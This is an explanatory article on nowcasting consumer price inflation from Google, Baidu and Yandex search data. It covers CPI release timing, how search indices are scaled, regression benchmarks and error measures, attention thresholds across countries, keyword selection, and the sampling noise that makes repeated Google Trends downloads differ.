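# Nowcasting consumer price inflation with search-query data

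## The delay in inflation figures and what a search index measures

A nowcast of consumer price inflation is an estimate of how fast prices are rising in the current or just-ended month, made before the statistical office publishes its own figure. Economists can make one using records of what people type into search engines. A government agency needs weeks to gather and check prices, while Google, China's Baidu and Russia's Yandex publish search statistics almost at once. Forecasters fit a statistical relation between searches and official inflation in past months, then apply it to the month whose official figure is still missing. Published findings differ on how much search data adds to simpler methods, partly because researchers use different tests.

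### The consumer price index and its calendar

The usual measure of consumer inflation is the consumer price index (CPI), the official index of the cost of a fixed basket of household purchases. In the United States, the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles it and weights each item by its share of household spending. Shelter made up about 36 percent of the American basket in December 2025, food 14 percent and gasoline 3 percent, according to the Bureau's *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) for January. The Bureau sets the average price level of 1982–84 at 100, so the January 2026 level of 325.252 means the basket cost about three and a quarter times as much as in that base period.

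Inflation is the rate of change of this index, over one month or over twelve. The index rose 0.4 percent over the month, from 324.054 in December 2025 to 325.252 in January 2026, and 2.4 percent over the year, from 317.671 in January 2025. Some of the monthly rise recurs every January. After removing the usual seasonal movement, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the monthly rise at 0.2 percent. The Bureau lists the seasonally adjusted monthly change and the unadjusted annual change as the two most commonly reported.

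Nowcasts of annual inflation can look more impressive than nowcasts of monthly inflation because annual rates for neighbouring months share eleven of their twelve monthly changes. Annual inflation fell from 2.7 percent in December 2025 to 2.4 percent in January 2026 because a monthly rise of 0.4 percent replaced one of roughly 0.7 percent from January 2025. Everything except the newest monthly change was already public, so a model can track annual inflation closely and still add very little to what is known.

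The delay follows from the way the Bureau of Labor Statistics gathers prices. Its collectors cover about 22,000 shops and other outlets and 6,000 housing units in 75 urban areas, and Bureau staff do about two-thirds of the price collection by visiting stores in person. According to the Bureau's *Consumer Price Index Frequently Asked Questions*, they collect prices throughout the month, in three periods of about ten days, because the index represents the whole month rather than a single date. Specialists then check the data and correct for changes in the goods themselves, such as when a 59-ounce container replaces a 64-ounce one.

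All of the searches made in January 2027, for example, will be on record on 1 February, when the newest official inflation figure will be December's. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Schedule of Releases for the Consumer Price Index*, December's figure is due on 13 January and January's at 8:30 in the morning on 11 February. In 2026 the January figure came out on 13 February. A forecaster who waits for the full month of searches therefore has a head start of ten days to two weeks, and one who uses only searches up to 20 January has about three weeks. A forecast made before 13 January would have to leave out December's inflation as well.

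The unadjusted American index is final on release, but the Bureau revises the seasonally adjusted one for up to five years. A study that uses today's adjusted series is therefore predicting numbers that nobody had at the time. The index is also estimated from a sample, and the standard error of its monthly change is 0.04 percentage points. A reported rise of 0.2 percent is therefore compatible with a true rise of between 0.12 and 0.28 percent.

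### October 2025, a month without a figure

In recent years the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has failed to publish a monthly inflation figure only once, for October 2025. Federal agencies shut down or ran on reduced staff from 1 October to 12 November because their funding had lapsed, and the Bureau collected no survey prices for October. It had already collected September's prices, and it published that month's index on 24 October, nine days late. On 21 November it cancelled the October report and moved the November report to 18 December, after the Federal Reserve's last meeting of the year (Bloomberg Government, *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data*, 2025). There was no new CPI figure for nearly eight weeks, from 24 October to 18 December.

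To keep the index running, the Bureau of Labor Statistics carried September 2025 prices forward into October, and for rents it used April's. The Bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* says that this can understate inflation when prices are generally rising, and that the correction for rents would come all at once in April 2026. Shelter costs rose 0.6 percent that month, compared with 0.3 percent in May. The April increase came partly from the correction, so search terms could not have predicted it.

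The gap also affected the figures a year later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) for October, published on 10 November 2026, gives the index as 337.511 but leaves the annual inflation rate blank, because there is no October 2025 index to compare it with. It does give an annual increase for gasoline, 37.4 percent, because the Bureau could obtain the October 2025 gasoline prices afterwards from sources other than its surveys.

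The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which runs its own nowcasting model, needed a monthly inflation rate for October 2025 to use in later nowcasts. It used the model's estimate as of 17 December 2025, then calculated November's rate from the resulting October price level and the official November one. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) describes both rates as model-dependent and unofficial. This is a strong case for nowcasts, but nobody can check the October estimate because there is no official monthly rate.

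### What the search companies report

Google Trends, the public tool behind most of this research, reports the relative popularity of a search term, not the number of searches. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the resulting shares from 0 to 100. According to the Google News Initiative, the company's programme for journalists, the highest point in the chosen period becomes 100 and every other point is relative to it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one search term. The last two columns show the index as a researcher would download it after March and again after April.

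| Month | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Index, downloaded after March | Index, downloaded after April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50,000 | 100 million | 0.050% | 100 | 83 |
| February | 60,000 | 150 million | 0.040% | 80 | 67 |
| March | 45,000 | 150 million | 0.030% | 60 | 50 |
| April | 90,000 | 150 million | 0.060% | – | 100 |

Between January and February, the number of searches for the term rises by a fifth, but the index falls by a fifth because all other searching grows faster. A falling line on Google Trends therefore does not necessarily mean that fewer people are looking up prices. Over a decade or more, as people start using search engines for new purposes, the index for an old topic can drift down without anyone losing interest in it.

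April's new peak changes every earlier value. This rescaling does not harm a regression on a single download, because the estimated coefficient adjusts to the new scale, but it causes errors if a researcher joins the March download to later values without putting both on the same scale. Google shows 0 for any term with few searches, so a zero does not necessarily mean that nobody searched for it. Google also drops repeated searches by the same person within a short time, leaves out searches made by its own products, including AI Mode, and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy. These fluctuations and the sampling make the values for rarely searched terms noisy.

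Hu, Mou and colleagues (2022), in *Using the Baidu index to understand Chinese interest in thyroid related diseases*, describe the Baidu Index as a weighted search frequency for each keyword and note that Baidu has not published the algorithm. The index is not capped at 100. For "thyroid nodule", the yearly total rose from 662,208 in 2011 to 4,898,745 in 2019. A measure of search volume grows when more people come online, even if each of them searches no more than before. Hu and colleagues also calculated a rate per internet user. Baidu offers desktop, mobile and combined versions of the index. The flu model in *Influenza surveillance with Baidu index and attention-based long short-term memory model* uses the combined version.

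Of the three, Yandex provides the most information. Its *Wordstat* tool gives both the number of queries containing a phrase and their percentage of all Yandex queries, so a researcher can tell whether a phrase's share fell because people searched for it less or because other searches increased. However, its monthly data begin only in January 2018, and one request covers at most five years, or sixty observations.

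### From car sales to a regression for inflation

The idea of using such series for current economic statistics goes back to two Google employees, the chief economist Hal Varian and the analyst Hyunyoung Choi. In their April 2009 post *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Varian and Choi (2009) suggested that searches for vehicle shopping in the first weeks of March might help predict March car sales, for which the official data would come out halfway through April. They were careful about the word "predict", since the searches and the sales take place in the same weeks and only the statistics come later.

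Choi and Varian (2012) then published a paper under the same title in *Economic Record*. Its examples are car sales, unemployment claims, travel planning and consumer confidence, but not inflation, which is in one respect a harder case for the method. Choi and Varian begin their 2011 manuscript with the complaint that official indicators come out several weeks late and that agencies often revise them months afterwards. The unadjusted US CPI comes out within two weeks of the month's end and is then final, so there is less delay to make up. According to Varian (2023), in *Nowcasting with Google Trends*, the 2012 paper went on to collect more than 3,000 citations.

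Its lasting contribution is a procedure, which Choi and Varian set out in slides for a talk at the San Francisco Fed: fit the best model available without search data, often one that uses only the past values of the series itself; add Google Trends as a further predictor; and see how much the forecasts improve. For inflation, the simplest version is

πₜ = α + φ₁πₜ₋₁ + … + φₚπₜ₋ₚ + βsₜ + εₜ

Here πₜ is inflation in month t, the figure to estimate. The terms πₜ₋₁ to πₜ₋ₚ are inflation in the previous p months, called "lags", and the coefficients φ₁ to φₚ measure how strongly each lag affects the estimate for month t. The constant α allows average inflation to differ from zero. The search index for month t is sₜ, and β is the change in estimated inflation when the index rises by one point. The error εₜ is the part of inflation that the equation doesn't explain.

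Suppose the equation has a single lag and past data give α = 0.05, φ₁ = 0.4 and β = 0.002. If December's monthly inflation was 0.3 percent and the search index for January is 60, the nowcast for January is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.002 × 60 = 0.29 percent. With an index of 80, the nowcast would be 0.33 percent. If β is zero, searches add nothing useful to what past inflation already provides. Most of the literature is about whether β differs from zero by enough to matter. With hundreds of keywords, the equation has too many coefficients to estimate reliably, so researchers use principal components (a few weighted averages of many series) or shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards zero.

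### Benchmarks and errors

Researchers measure any gain from search data against a benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the random walk, which uses last month's inflation as the nowcast for this month. It does badly for monthly inflation, which is volatile, and much better for annual inflation, because consecutive annual rates have eleven months of price changes in common. An autoregression, which is the equation above without the search term, is the natural comparison because any difference between its nowcasts and those of the full equation is due to the searches.

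A seasonal ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model can also work with changes in a series whose level drifts. Its predictors include recent forecast errors and terms from the same month a year earlier. These seasonal terms are important for unadjusted data. In October 2026, for example, American gasoline prices fell by 0.7 percent before seasonal adjustment but rose by 1.0 percent after it. Search volumes are also seasonal, so a keyword that only follows the calendar will look informative when compared with a benchmark that ignores seasonality.

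Researchers usually compare two models by their root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. If a benchmark misses monthly inflation by 0.2, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 percentage points over four months, and a model with searches misses by 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, the mean squared errors are 0.025 and 0.015, and the RMSEs are 0.158 and 0.122. Relative RMSE is the search model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's. Here it is 0.77, which means the search model's typical error is 23 percent smaller. A value above 1 would mean that the searches had made the estimates less accurate. The same model may score 0.77 against a random walk and 1.02 against an autoregression, so the ratio means little unless the reader knows which benchmark was used.

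The gain over four months could also be luck. The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, checks for this by taking the difference between the two models' squared errors each month and comparing the average difference with how much the differences vary. In the example, the differences are 0.03, 0, 0 and 0.01. Three-quarters of the gain comes from the first month, and the average is about one and a half times its standard error, where researchers usually want about two. Four observations are also far too few for the test. When the benchmark is the same equation without the search term, the test tends to miss real improvements, because estimating an extra coefficient adds error to the larger model's forecasts.

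### Fitting the past and predicting new months

All of these measures can be calculated in two ways, which may give very different results. In-sample fit is how well a model matches the data used to build it. In an ordinary regression, adding a predictor never makes this fit worse, even if the predictor is pure noise. With sixty months of data and sixty free coefficients, the match is perfect whatever the keywords. Significance tests on single keywords offer limited protection when the list is long, because among 200 terms unrelated to prices, about ten will pass at the usual 5 percent level. These are spurious keywords, whose past correlation with inflation is an accident and disappears in new data.

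An out-of-sample test nowcasts each month using only the data a forecaster would have had at the time. The researcher estimates the coefficients on data up to, say, December 2019, nowcasts January 2020 inflation with January's searches, and records the error. The researcher then adds January's inflation to the data, estimates the model again, and repeats the process for February. The January nowcast can use January's searches because they were available before the official inflation figure, but it can't use that figure itself.

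The rule also applies to the choice of keywords, which is easy to overlook. If someone picks the terms that correlated best with inflation from 2010 to 2025 and then runs the month-by-month exercise from 2020 onwards, they have already used the test months to build the model. The model will look more accurate than it is, even if the coefficients at each step are estimated using only the data available at the time.

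## Why searches might track prices, and the keywords each theory suggests

A forecaster who chooses keywords from economic theory before checking their fit avoids using the test months to build the model. Searches might track prices for four main reasons. People may look up inflation because they expect it or because they have noticed it. They may also be comparing prices before they buy something, or following the exchange rate, interest rates and other things that affect prices later. Each explanation suggests different keywords and timing.

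### Four links between prices and searches

People who expect prices to rise have a reason to look for information. They may decide to buy a fridge now rather than in the spring, or to ask for a larger pay rise, and if enough of them do so, they help cause the increase they expected. Searches should then rise weeks or months before the official index does. The obvious keywords are "inflation" and "inflation forecast". In a 2011 study of the United States, Guzman used searches for "inflation" to measure expected inflation. The main weakness is that a search doesn't show what the person expects. Someone who types "inflation" may be worried about rising prices, may have heard that inflation is coming down, or may be researching an essay.

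Attention works in the opposite direction, from prices to searches. People notice a price rise in a shop or on the news and then search for terms such as "price increase" or "food prices". The expected sign is again positive, but the searches come in the same month as the price rise or later. A delay of a few days doesn't matter for a nowcast, because the searches still come before the official figure. A delay of a month or more makes them nearly useless, because the model already includes last month's inflation. News coverage adds to this problem because January's official figure comes out in February and prompts searches, so part of February's search index may only reflect January's inflation.

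Shoppers have more to gain from comparing prices when prices are changing quickly, and some of them switch to cheaper substitutes. On a page for advertisers, Google (2022) reported growing British interest in several "second-hand" searches between August 2021 and July 2022. This theory suggests keywords that combine the name of a good with "price", "cheap" or "used". In *Knitting Multi-Annual High-Frequency Google Trends to Predict Inflation and Consumption*, Bleher and Dimpfl (2022) built an index of prices searched online. The searches should come in the month of the purchase or shortly before. Searches for bargains and substitutes should be positively correlated with prices, but the sign is unclear for searches for the product itself. Searches for "air conditioner" may increase because a heatwave is pushing up demand and prices, or because shops have cut prices in a sale.

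The remaining explanation starts from the causes of inflation. A weaker currency makes imports more expensive, higher wages raise firms' costs, and faster money growth or lower interest rates encourage spending. These changes take months to reach consumer prices, so searches for "exchange rate" or "wages" might give early warning. Searches for "interest rates" could precede either higher or lower inflation, because central banks raise rates when inflation is already high, and the increase later lowers it. A more basic weakness is that exchange rates and interest rates are published every day, so a forecaster can put them straight into the model. Searches for them help only if they add information, such as how worried people are.

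### Seed keywords for Russia

*Assessment of Inflation Expectations of the Russian Population* (Shcherbakov, 2025) lists the keywords that 14 earlier studies used. The table below groups examples of Russian keywords, translated into English, by the explanation that suggests them. Terms marked with an asterisk are illustrations, and the rest come from a 2022 study by Petrova or from Shcherbakov's own list. The key rate is the main interest rate of the Bank of Russia, the country's central bank.

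| Explanation | Detailed list: basket items | General list: macroeconomic terms | Expected sign | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | "will petrol prices go up"* | "inflation", "inflation forecast"* | Positive | Weeks or months before prices rise |
| Attention | "petrol price", "gas price", "food prices" | "inflation", "prices are rising", "consumer price index" | Positive | Same month or later |
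| Shopping | "cheap sugar"*, "used fridge"* | None | Positive for bargains and substitutes, unclear for the item itself | Same month or shortly before |
| Macroeconomic causes | "imported car price"* | "dollar exchange rate", "key rate", "central bank", "wages"* | Positive for wages, unclear for the others | Months before |

It is unclear whether searches for "dollar exchange rate" should rise or fall with inflation, because Russians look up the rate whenever it moves sharply. Shcherbakov found that searches surged in months when the dollar rose or fell quickly against the rouble, although only a rising dollar makes imports more expensive.

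A complete detailed list is impractical. The Russian basket contains more than 550 goods and services, and people can phrase a search for each in many ways. Many of these searches would be so rare that the index would consist mostly of sampling noise. But researchers can check basket items one at a time, for example by comparing searches for "petrol price" with the official price index for petrol. General terms attract far more searches but are harder to interpret. "Inflation" appears in two rows of the table, and researchers can tell which explanation applies only from the timing.

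### Why people might ignore low inflation

Researchers have studied attention more closely than the other explanations. The usual theory, rational inattention, is that following inflation takes time and effort, which isn't worthwhile when inflation is low and stable. Suppose a household assumes that inflation is at its usual 2 percent, and following the figures would take $32 worth of its time a year. Being wrong by one percentage point costs it $8 a year, and the cost rises with the square of the error. At 3 percent inflation the household loses only $8, so it doesn't follow the figures. At 4 percent it loses $32, and above that looking inflation up is worthwhile.

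These amounts are invented, but the reasoning implies that people used to high inflation should have a higher threshold, because their usual rate is higher. People should also start searching when inflation is unusually low, since at 0 percent the error is again two points.

Korenok, Munro and Chen, in *Inflation and attention thresholds*, looked for attention thresholds in 37 countries using internet searches and, where enough people used it, Twitter. Their model fits one slope between inflation and attention below the threshold and another above it, and estimates the threshold from the data. Homeniuk (2025), in *Inflation Attention Threshold in Ukraine*, reproduces the estimates, which range from 1.24 percent inflation in Norway to 9.48 percent in Turkey, with the United States at 3.55 percent. As the theory predicts, thresholds tend to be higher in countries with higher average inflation.

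The pattern on either side of the threshold varies more across countries. In 15 of the 37 countries, including the United States, Germany and France, inflation and searches had no statistically significant relation below the threshold. In 12 others, the relation was significant but weaker below the threshold than above it. In the remaining 10, including Brazil and Japan, it was stronger below the threshold, which simple inattention doesn't explain.

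In *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023), the economist Oliver Pfäuti used household inflation expectations instead of searches to estimate an American threshold of about 4 percent, measured as an annualised quarterly rate. The estimate from search data is about the same.

For the euro area, Buelens (2023), in *Googling "Inflation"*, found that searches for the word rise with inflation, and faster when inflation is higher, with large differences between members. Homeniuk describes the method as similar to that of Korenok and colleagues, whose threshold estimates for euro-area members range from 1.37 percent in Ireland to 4.65 percent in Estonia. At 3 percent inflation, some countries would be past their threshold and others well below it, so a single coefficient for the whole euro area would suit few of them.

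Buelens also found that people in some countries searched for "inflation" after monetary policy decisions or when their own economic situation got worse. This is a problem for nowcasting because an interest-rate decision can push up the search index in a month when inflation hasn't changed.

The same pattern appears outside search data. The Banque de France counted mentions of inflation on social media and in the press, and found that they didn't vary with inflation while it was low but increased sharply once it passed a certain level.

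### Ukraine's threshold of about 10 percent

Homeniuk's study of Ukraine covers the 61 months from January 2017 to January 2022. It uses the Google Trends index for "inflation" in Ukrainian and Russian, adjusted for the season. The adjustment is important because the searches peak in November and December and again from March to May. One likely reason is that students are writing term papers then. The equation is

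yₜ = α₁ + β₁xₜ + α₂I(xₜ > γ) + β₂(xₜ − γ)₊ + eₜ

where yₜ is the search index and xₜ is annual inflation. The threshold is γ. I(xₜ > γ) equals 1 when inflation is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so α₂ is the size of any sudden jump. The term (xₜ − γ)₊ is the distance above the threshold, or 0 below it, which allows the slope to change from β₁ to β₁ + β₂. As before, eₜ is the error.

Homeniuk estimated the threshold at 9.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.9 to 10.9. Below the threshold, the search index rises by 0.64 points for each percentage point of inflation. At the threshold, the index jumps from 55.1 to 65.5. Above it, the index falls by 2.7 points for each further percentage point of inflation, possibly because people get used to high inflation after the initial shock.

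The threshold's location is fairly robust. It stays between 9.9 and 10.2 percent when Homeniuk uses inflation from one to three months earlier, and it is 9.1 percent for searches within Google's news category. A companion paper, *The Double-Digit Trigger* (Homeniuk, 2025), found a threshold of 9 to 10 percent in how often members of parliament said "inflation". The size of the jump is much less certain, with a confidence interval of −6.9 to 17.4 points.

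Homeniuk excluded 2014–16 and the months after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 from these results because people had more urgent things to look up. During 2014 and early 2015, Ukrainian inflation climbed above 50 percent while searches for "inflation" declined. Excluding these periods makes sense for describing normal behaviour, but a forecaster at the time would still have had to produce a nowcast, and the search index would have misled them.

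### A regression estimated in calm years

The linear regression in the previous section has a single coefficient β for the search index, so it cannot capture a threshold. In a country such as the United States, where searches barely respond to inflation below the threshold, a regression estimated on years of low inflation will put β close to zero. The researcher may then drop "inflation" as a useless keyword. If the keyword stays in, the model will hardly react when inflation passes the threshold and searches surge, even though searches are most informative then.

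In Ukraine the problem would be different, because the relation below the threshold is weakly positive. A forecaster who knew only that part of Homeniuk's equation and reversed it to estimate inflation from the search index would use the formula inflation = (index − 48.8) / 0.643. The table shows what happens to this estimate when inflation goes above 9.9 percent.

| Actual inflation | Search index from the full equation | Inflation implied by the calm-period line |
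|---|---|---|
| 6% | 52.6 | 6% |
| Just above 9.9% | 65.5 | 26% |
| 14% | 54.5 | 9% |

An actual nowcasting regression would make smaller errors than these, because random variation in searches would reduce β and past inflation would keep the estimate closer to recent levels. But no straight line can fit two months that both have an index of about 54.5 when inflation was 9 percent in one and 14 percent in the other.

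One remedy is to estimate separate coefficients for high and low inflation. The forecaster can usually tell which to use from last month's official figure. But estimating the high-inflation coefficient requires past months of high inflation, and many countries had few of those between 2004, when Google Trends data begin, and 2021.

Even a model with two coefficients may fail after a surge. Korenok and Munro, in *The Rockets and Feathers of Inflation Attention*, found that in countries where inflation had returned to normal, attention remained two to three times higher than before the surge. A model estimated while inflation was rising would therefore overestimate inflation as it fell. News coverage also remained high. The European Central Bank's (ECB, 2025) index of euro-area news coverage, which has a correlation of 0.85 with inflation, was still above its pre-surge level in August 2025.

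### Searches and newspaper headlines in the United States

*The Demand and Supply of Information about Inflation* (Marcellino and Stevanovic, 2022) measures people's demand for information about inflation by Google searches for "inflation", and the supply by the share of *Wall Street Journal* headlines containing a word that begins with "inflat". In US data from 2004 to March 2022, the in-sample correlation with annual CPI inflation was 0.74 for searches and 0.68 for headlines.

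Marcellino and Stevanovic then tested whether searches and headlines help explain expected inflation beyond what its own previous value explains. For consumers in the University of Michigan survey, and for businesses and consumers in two Federal Reserve surveys, only searches were statistically significant. For professional forecasters, headlines were generally more important than searches. This is plausible, since professional forecasters are more likely than most consumers to read the *Wall Street Journal*.

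Adding searches and headlines raised adjusted R², the share of variation explained after a penalty for extra predictors, only slightly for the Michigan survey, from 0.77 to 0.78. For professional forecasters' estimates of current inflation, adjusted R² doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. A later paper, *Inflation, Attention and Expectations*, reports that professional forecasters update their expectations more quickly when attention is high.

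Marcellino and Stevanovic studied timing with a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each series depends on the past values of all the series. Consumer expectations and inflation both rose after an unexpected increase in searches. Such increases accounted for 11 percent of the variance of the model's inflation forecast errors three months ahead and 21 percent a year ahead, compared with 4 to 5 percent for unexpected increases in headlines.

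This seems to support the expectations explanation, but it depends on the timing Marcellino and Stevanovic assume. In their model, searches can affect inflation in the same month, but inflation can't affect searches until the next month because the official figures come out later. Shoppers can notice price rises before those figures are published. If someone notices a higher price on the 5th and looks up inflation on the 6th, the model would count that search as a cause of the price rise.

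Their forecast test avoids this difficulty because a nowcast needs only a stable relation between searches and inflation, not a causal one. They added searches to each of 14 models of annual CPI inflation and compared its nowcasts from June 2007 to March 2022 with those of the same model without searches.

| Months compared | Models that searches improved, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| All months | 11 |
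| Since 2020 | 14 |
| Highest tenth of inflation rates | 14 |
| Lowest tenth of inflation rates | 0 |

These counts don't show how large the improvements were. Marcellino and Stevanovic describe the gains over the whole period, relative to an autoregression with two lags, as minor or non-existent. The two rows with perfect scores also overlap, because both include the 2021–22 inflation surge.

The failure at very low inflation fits the idea that people also search when inflation is unusually low. A model with a positive coefficient on searches would then predict higher inflation just as prices were falling. In Marcellino and Stevanovic's regressions for expected inflation, that coefficient often turned negative in such periods.

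### Choosing keywords in advance or by past correlation

Choosing keywords in advance keeps the list short and gives most of them an expected sign, so a researcher has reason to be suspicious if "wages" gets a negative coefficient. But economists may not know which words people use. Shcherbakov found that in 2024 Yandex received an average of 747,544 searches a month for "inflation" in Russian but only 27,652 for "inflationary", which looks like a reasonable keyword to add.

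Choosing keywords by their past correlation with inflation can find terms that no economist would think of. Researchers used to do this with Google Correlate, a discontinued tool that listed the terms whose search history best matched a given series. But comparing inflation with millions of terms is certain to produce some spurious matches, and researchers can't use theory to identify them if they had no reason to include those terms. Many researchers therefore start with keywords based on theory and then expand the list, for example by using a language model to suggest related terms.

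Another way to choose keywords in advance is to take them from central bank texts, as Shcherbakov did. The Bank of Russia tries to influence expected inflation through its public statements, so people may look up the words it uses most. Shcherbakov collected 286 press releases, speeches, interviews and press conference transcripts from 2014 to 2024. In a simple word count, the most frequent words were "inflation", "bank" and "rate".

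Shcherbakov also used two language models to reduce each text to a few keywords. Without further training, their top results were "finance", "analytics" and "market analytics", which are too broad. Shcherbakov then trained them on 26,932 economic news stories that editors had tagged with keywords. The results were better but included "OPEC" and "pension system", which Shcherbakov removed by hand. Shcherbakov combined the word count with the models' results to get four groups of keywords: inflation, the central bank, the exchange rate and the key rate.

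The method is easier to repeat than one economist's judgement, although it still required some judgement. Its main limitation is that it finds the central bank's vocabulary, not the public's. A press release is unlikely to contain an ordinary phrase such as "prices went up", which Petrova included. Shcherbakov acknowledges this and suggests comparing the list with the words people use on social media.

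Shcherbakov estimated 26 models on data from 2018 to 2023 and tested how well they predicted seasonally adjusted monthly inflation in Russia for each month of 2024. The best model used the previous month's growth in searches for all four keyword groups combined. Its RMSE was 0.249 percentage points, compared with 0.290 for the best model that used a survey of the inflation people had noticed (a relative RMSE of 0.86). The benchmark, an ARIMA model with no additional predictors, was not among the ten most accurate models. No model that used the dollar exchange rate was among them either, but one that used searches for the exchange rate had an RMSE of 0.272. This is some evidence that these searches have predictive value beyond that of the rate itself.

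Twelve forecasts are too few to establish differences of this size, and the best of 26 models will look good partly by luck. Shcherbakov also chose the keywords using collected texts that include some from 2024, the test year, though without using that year's inflation figures. In 2024, about 65 percent of the searches in the combined total were for the exchange rate and only 4 percent were for "inflation".

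### Can people reveal a figure they don't know?

One objection is that nobody knows the current month's CPI. The statistical office needs thousands of prices to calculate it, and a household sees only the few it pays. Shcherbakov adds that there is no evidence that all internet users understand the word "inflation" correctly. Many people also have little idea of the inflation rate. In *Self-Reported and Revealed Inflation Inattention*, Buelens and Lindén measure this in the euro area by the share of people who answer "don't know" when asked about inflation and by how well the other answers match the official rate.

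Searches could still track inflation because people know the prices of the things they buy, and a search index combines searches from many people. Suppose households' own inflation rates are normally distributed around the official rate, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and a household looks up prices only if its own rate is above 8 percent. About 7 percent of households search when official inflation is 2 percent, 16 percent when it is 4 percent, and 31 percent when it is 6 percent. The search index therefore tracks inflation even though no household knows the official figure, and it rises faster as inflation gets higher, much as Buelens found.

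This works only if households' differences from the official rate cancel out, and they won't if most people pay attention to the same few prices. Drivers see the petrol price every time they pass a filling station, but petrol has a far smaller weight in the American basket than shelter, and many people notice a change in their rent only once a year. A search index could therefore follow petrol and food prices closely and still miss much of the movement in the CPI.

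Marcellino and Stevanovic's results offer some support for this. Recent CPI inflation helped explain the inflation that American consumers and businesses expected, but lost its importance once the regression included gasoline prices. Searches remained significant, so they were not simply a substitute for the price of gasoline. However, these regressions explain expected inflation, and a good predictor of expectations can still predict the CPI poorly.

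According to the Kyiv Post, the National Bank of Ukraine's October 2025 report used 10 percent inflation as the "attention level" for individual components of the CPI and found that prices were rising faster than that in 56 percent of them. Overall inflation had slowed to 11.9 percent in September.

The objection is therefore strongest against general terms, which depend on people having some idea of overall inflation. Keywords for basket items require only that people notice a particular price. A forecaster who uses them has to choose a weight for each one, because the number of searches for a product is a poor measure of its share of household spending. The forecaster could use official basket weights, but these would give the most weight to rent, and most households rarely see a new rent.

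## Studies of how reliable search data are

Each search index contains measurement error because Google calculates it from a sample of searches. A researcher who requests the same term, country and period from Google Trends on two different days can get two different series. The differences are small for very popular terms, but for rarer ones they can change the result of a regression.

### How much two downloads differ

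Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, made the same request for "GDP growth" several times, covering January 2009 to January 2019. The correlation between any two of three downloads was 0.50 to 0.56 for Brazil and 0.52 to 0.66 for the United States. One of the Brazilian downloads peaked on a different date from the other two.

Cebrián and Domenech (2022), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, found smaller differences for searches about four Austrian cities. They made each request on 4 February 2021 and repeated it five times over the next four weeks. The repeats had correlations of 0.79 to 0.94 with the original. They then used the same model to forecast tourist arrivals from each download, changing only the day of the download. For forecasts one month ahead, the gap between the highest and lowest forecast ranged from 2,196 arrivals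 in Innsbruck to 5,949 in Salzburg. In Salzburg and Graz, the gap could exceed 5 percent of average monthly arrivals.

Search data are noisier for rarer terms. In *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, Cebrián and Domenech model the number of times a term appears in Google's sample as a binomial variable. If a term appears 200 times in an average month, the standard deviation is about √200, or 14, which is 7 percent of the average. For a term that appears 20 times, it is about 4.5, or 22 percent. Data for keywords about single items in the consumer basket, such as "cheap sugar", are therefore likely to be much noisier than data for "inflation", especially in small countries. Google doesn't publish the size of its sample, so researchers have to measure the noise by repeating their requests.

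### Averaging several downloads

The usual remedy is to download the series on several days and take the average. Suppose each download equals the true index plus an independent error u with variance σ². The variances of independent errors add up, and dividing their sum by n divides its variance by n², so

Var((u₁ + … + uₙ) / n) = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

Averaging seven downloads cuts the noise variance to a seventh. The typical size of the error falls more slowly, with the square root of the number of downloads, so it takes four downloads to halve it. Each download must come from a new sample, because two downloads from the same sample contain the same error.

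If single downloads have a correlation of r with each other, two separate averages of n downloads should have a correlation of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Medeiros and Pires's results roughly fit this formula. Their single downloads had an average correlation of 0.54 for Brazil and 0.58 for the United States, so averages of seven should have correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. The measured correlations were 0.92 and 0.95.

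Averaging also improved forecasts. Medeiros and Pires nowcast new cases of severe acute respiratory syndrome in Brazil in 2020, using only pandemic-related searches. Nowcasts from eight single downloads had RMSEs of 901 to 1,341 cases a day, with a mean of 1,058. Averaging all eight downloads reduced the RMSE to 889. For deaths, the averaged series had an RMSE of 149, compared with a mean of 159 for single downloads, although the best single download had an RMSE of 144.

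An inflation forecaster has limited time to download the data repeatedly. Google keeps one sample for the last seven days and a separate historical one that ends 72 hours before the request. The historical sample would therefore cover all of January 2027 from about 4 February. Seven daily downloads starting then would end on 10 February, only a day before the official inflation figure comes out.

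Averaging also changes the scale. Each download is scaled so that its highest month equals 100, but noise makes the peak fall in different months, so the average never reaches 100. In Cebrián and Domenech's simulation of a rare term, a single download ranged from 18 to 100, while the average of 20 downloads ranged from 27 to 81. A forecaster who has averaged the history therefore can't simply add one new download to the end.

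### What noise does to a regression

Suppose inflation depends on the true index s with coefficient β, but the researcher observes x = s + u, where u is sampling noise. The noise makes x vary more without making it follow inflation any better. In a large sample, a regression of inflation on x gives a coefficient of about

β × Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(u))

The fraction is below 1, so the noise biases the coefficient towards zero. The fraction also equals r, the correlation between two downloads. If the true β is 0.002 and r is 0.54, a single download gives a coefficient of about 0.0011, and an average of seven gives about 0.0018. The bias is worse if the regression includes past inflation, which accounts for some of the true movement in searches but none of the noise.

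A smaller coefficient is appropriate when the nowcast uses data as noisy as the data used to estimate the coefficient, because the forecaster should react less to an unreliable index. But a forecaster who estimates the coefficient from averaged data and then applies it to a single new download, which is noisier, will overreact to noise.

Noise can also make published results look too strong. In *When Samples Shape Significance*, Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026) re-examined 24 papers that used Google Trends data and appeared in leading economics journals. They downloaded the search data again on 40 different days and repeated the original analyses each time, which gave 3,640 new results. On average, the t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) were 31 percent smaller than in the published papers. Only 55 percent of the new results were significant at the 5 percent level, compared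 with 85 percent of the originals, and 9 percent of the new results had the opposite sign to the original.

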